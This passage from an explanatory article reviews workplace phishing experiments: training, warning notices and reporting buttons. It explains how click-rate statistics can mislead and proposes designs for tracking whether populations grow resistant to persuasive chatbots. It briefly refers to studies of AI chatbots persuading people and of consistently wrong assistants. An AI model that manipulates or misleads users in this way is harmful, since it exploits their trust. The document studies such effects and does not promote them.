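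Training at the healthcare organisation helped a little. The 1.7 points are an average over everyone assigned to training, including people who had never seen the training page because they hadn't yet clicked on a test email. The effect on those who saw it is probably larger. But more than half of the visits to the page lasted under ten seconds, and people completed the training on only 24% of visits.

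People who completed an interactive version of the training were 19% less likely to click later than people who received it but didn't finish. More careful people may have been more likely to finish, although those who finished the non-interactive version showed no such reduction. Staff also had to take a separate security course every year, and those who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it a year earlier.

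Ho and colleagues describe another experiment in which training worked no better than emails that warned of consequences for failing future tests. Perhaps the useful part of training is the reminder that phishing exists.

Warnings on the emails worked far better. At the large company, a random third of the staff saw a short notice above each test email warning that it looked suspicious, and another third saw a notice that also gave reasons. The first group clicked on about 3.6% of the emails and the second on about 3.3%, compared with 10.1% in the group without notices. As with the chatbots, reminding people just before they had to decide helped. But the company put notices only on its test emails, not on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so some people may have learned that a notice meant a test. In practice, false alarms could teach people to ignore the notices.

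### How phishing figures can mislead

At the healthcare organisation, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. The share who have ever clicked can only go up, so this rise doesn't show that staff grew more careless. If everyone had a constant 9.7% chance of clicking each month, about 56% would have clicked at least once after eight months (1 − 0.903⁸). At the large company, the same calculation with a constant 5.67% chance gives 37%, a little more than the actual 32%. The likely reason is that some people clicked repeatedly (one employee fell for six of the eight emails), so the clicks came from fewer individuals.

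The monthly click rate can also mislead because some emails are much more convincing than others. At the healthcare organisation, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the least effective email and 30.8% on the most effective. If an employer sent the most convincing email in January and the least convincing in June, its click rate would fall by 29 points, about 17 times the effect of the training, even if nobody had learned anything. If it sent them in the opposite order, the training would seem to have made people much more likely to click.

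In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth (2025) tracked more than 1,300 employees of 20 organisations for a year and found that continuous tests and training halved the rate of successful attacks within six months. Emails that were easier to spot could explain the fall, unless an untrained group received the same emails and didn't improve. Ho and colleagues make this objection to earlier workplace studies in which failure rates fell over time.

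Employees can also resist phishing by reporting it. The large company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it at a steady rate for 15 months. Those who received positive feedback on their reports went on to report more. About 10% of the reports of test emails arrived within five minutes. An organisation can therefore use its most alert employees to protect the others, even if training hardly changes how often the average person clicks.

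Human experts wrote the company's test emails, and each attack relied on an email, which couldn't respond to a recipient's doubts. Resistance to a chatbot that answers objections could develop differently.

### Are whole populations changing?

The phishing experiments lasted 15 months at most, each in a single organisation, and most of the AI experiments were over within an hour, so they can't show whether a whole country is becoming harder to persuade. The larger effect in the second petition experiment doesn't mean that the British public had become more compliant either, because the experiment differed from the first in many other ways.

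An average can also move in the opposite direction from the groups that make it up. Suppose that experienced staff click on 6% of test emails and newcomers on 12%, and that newcomers make up a tenth of the workforce. The overall rate is 6.6%. A year later, experienced staff click on 5.5% and newcomers on 11%, but the company has grown and newcomers are now three tenths of the workforce. The overall rate has risen to about 7.2%, even though both groups have become more careful. Tóth found that staff turnover made awareness fluctuate in the organisations studied. The same could happen across a whole population as new users start talking to chatbots.

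National figures on fraud losses wouldn't settle the question either. Losses can rise because people become easier to fool, criminals send more messages, the messages become more convincing, or victims lose more money each time.

A better test would use the same model, instructions and request every year, on a fresh random sample of the population with its own control group. If the chatbot's effect shrank from year to year, the population would have become more resistant to that chatbot. A second group could talk to the newest model, which would show whether chatbots were improving faster than the public was adapting.

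Commercial models make it difficult to test people against the same persuader over many years, because companies withdraw them. For this reason, the study of consistently wrong assistants had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for its last experiment. A team that started in 2027 with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, could still use the same model ten years later.
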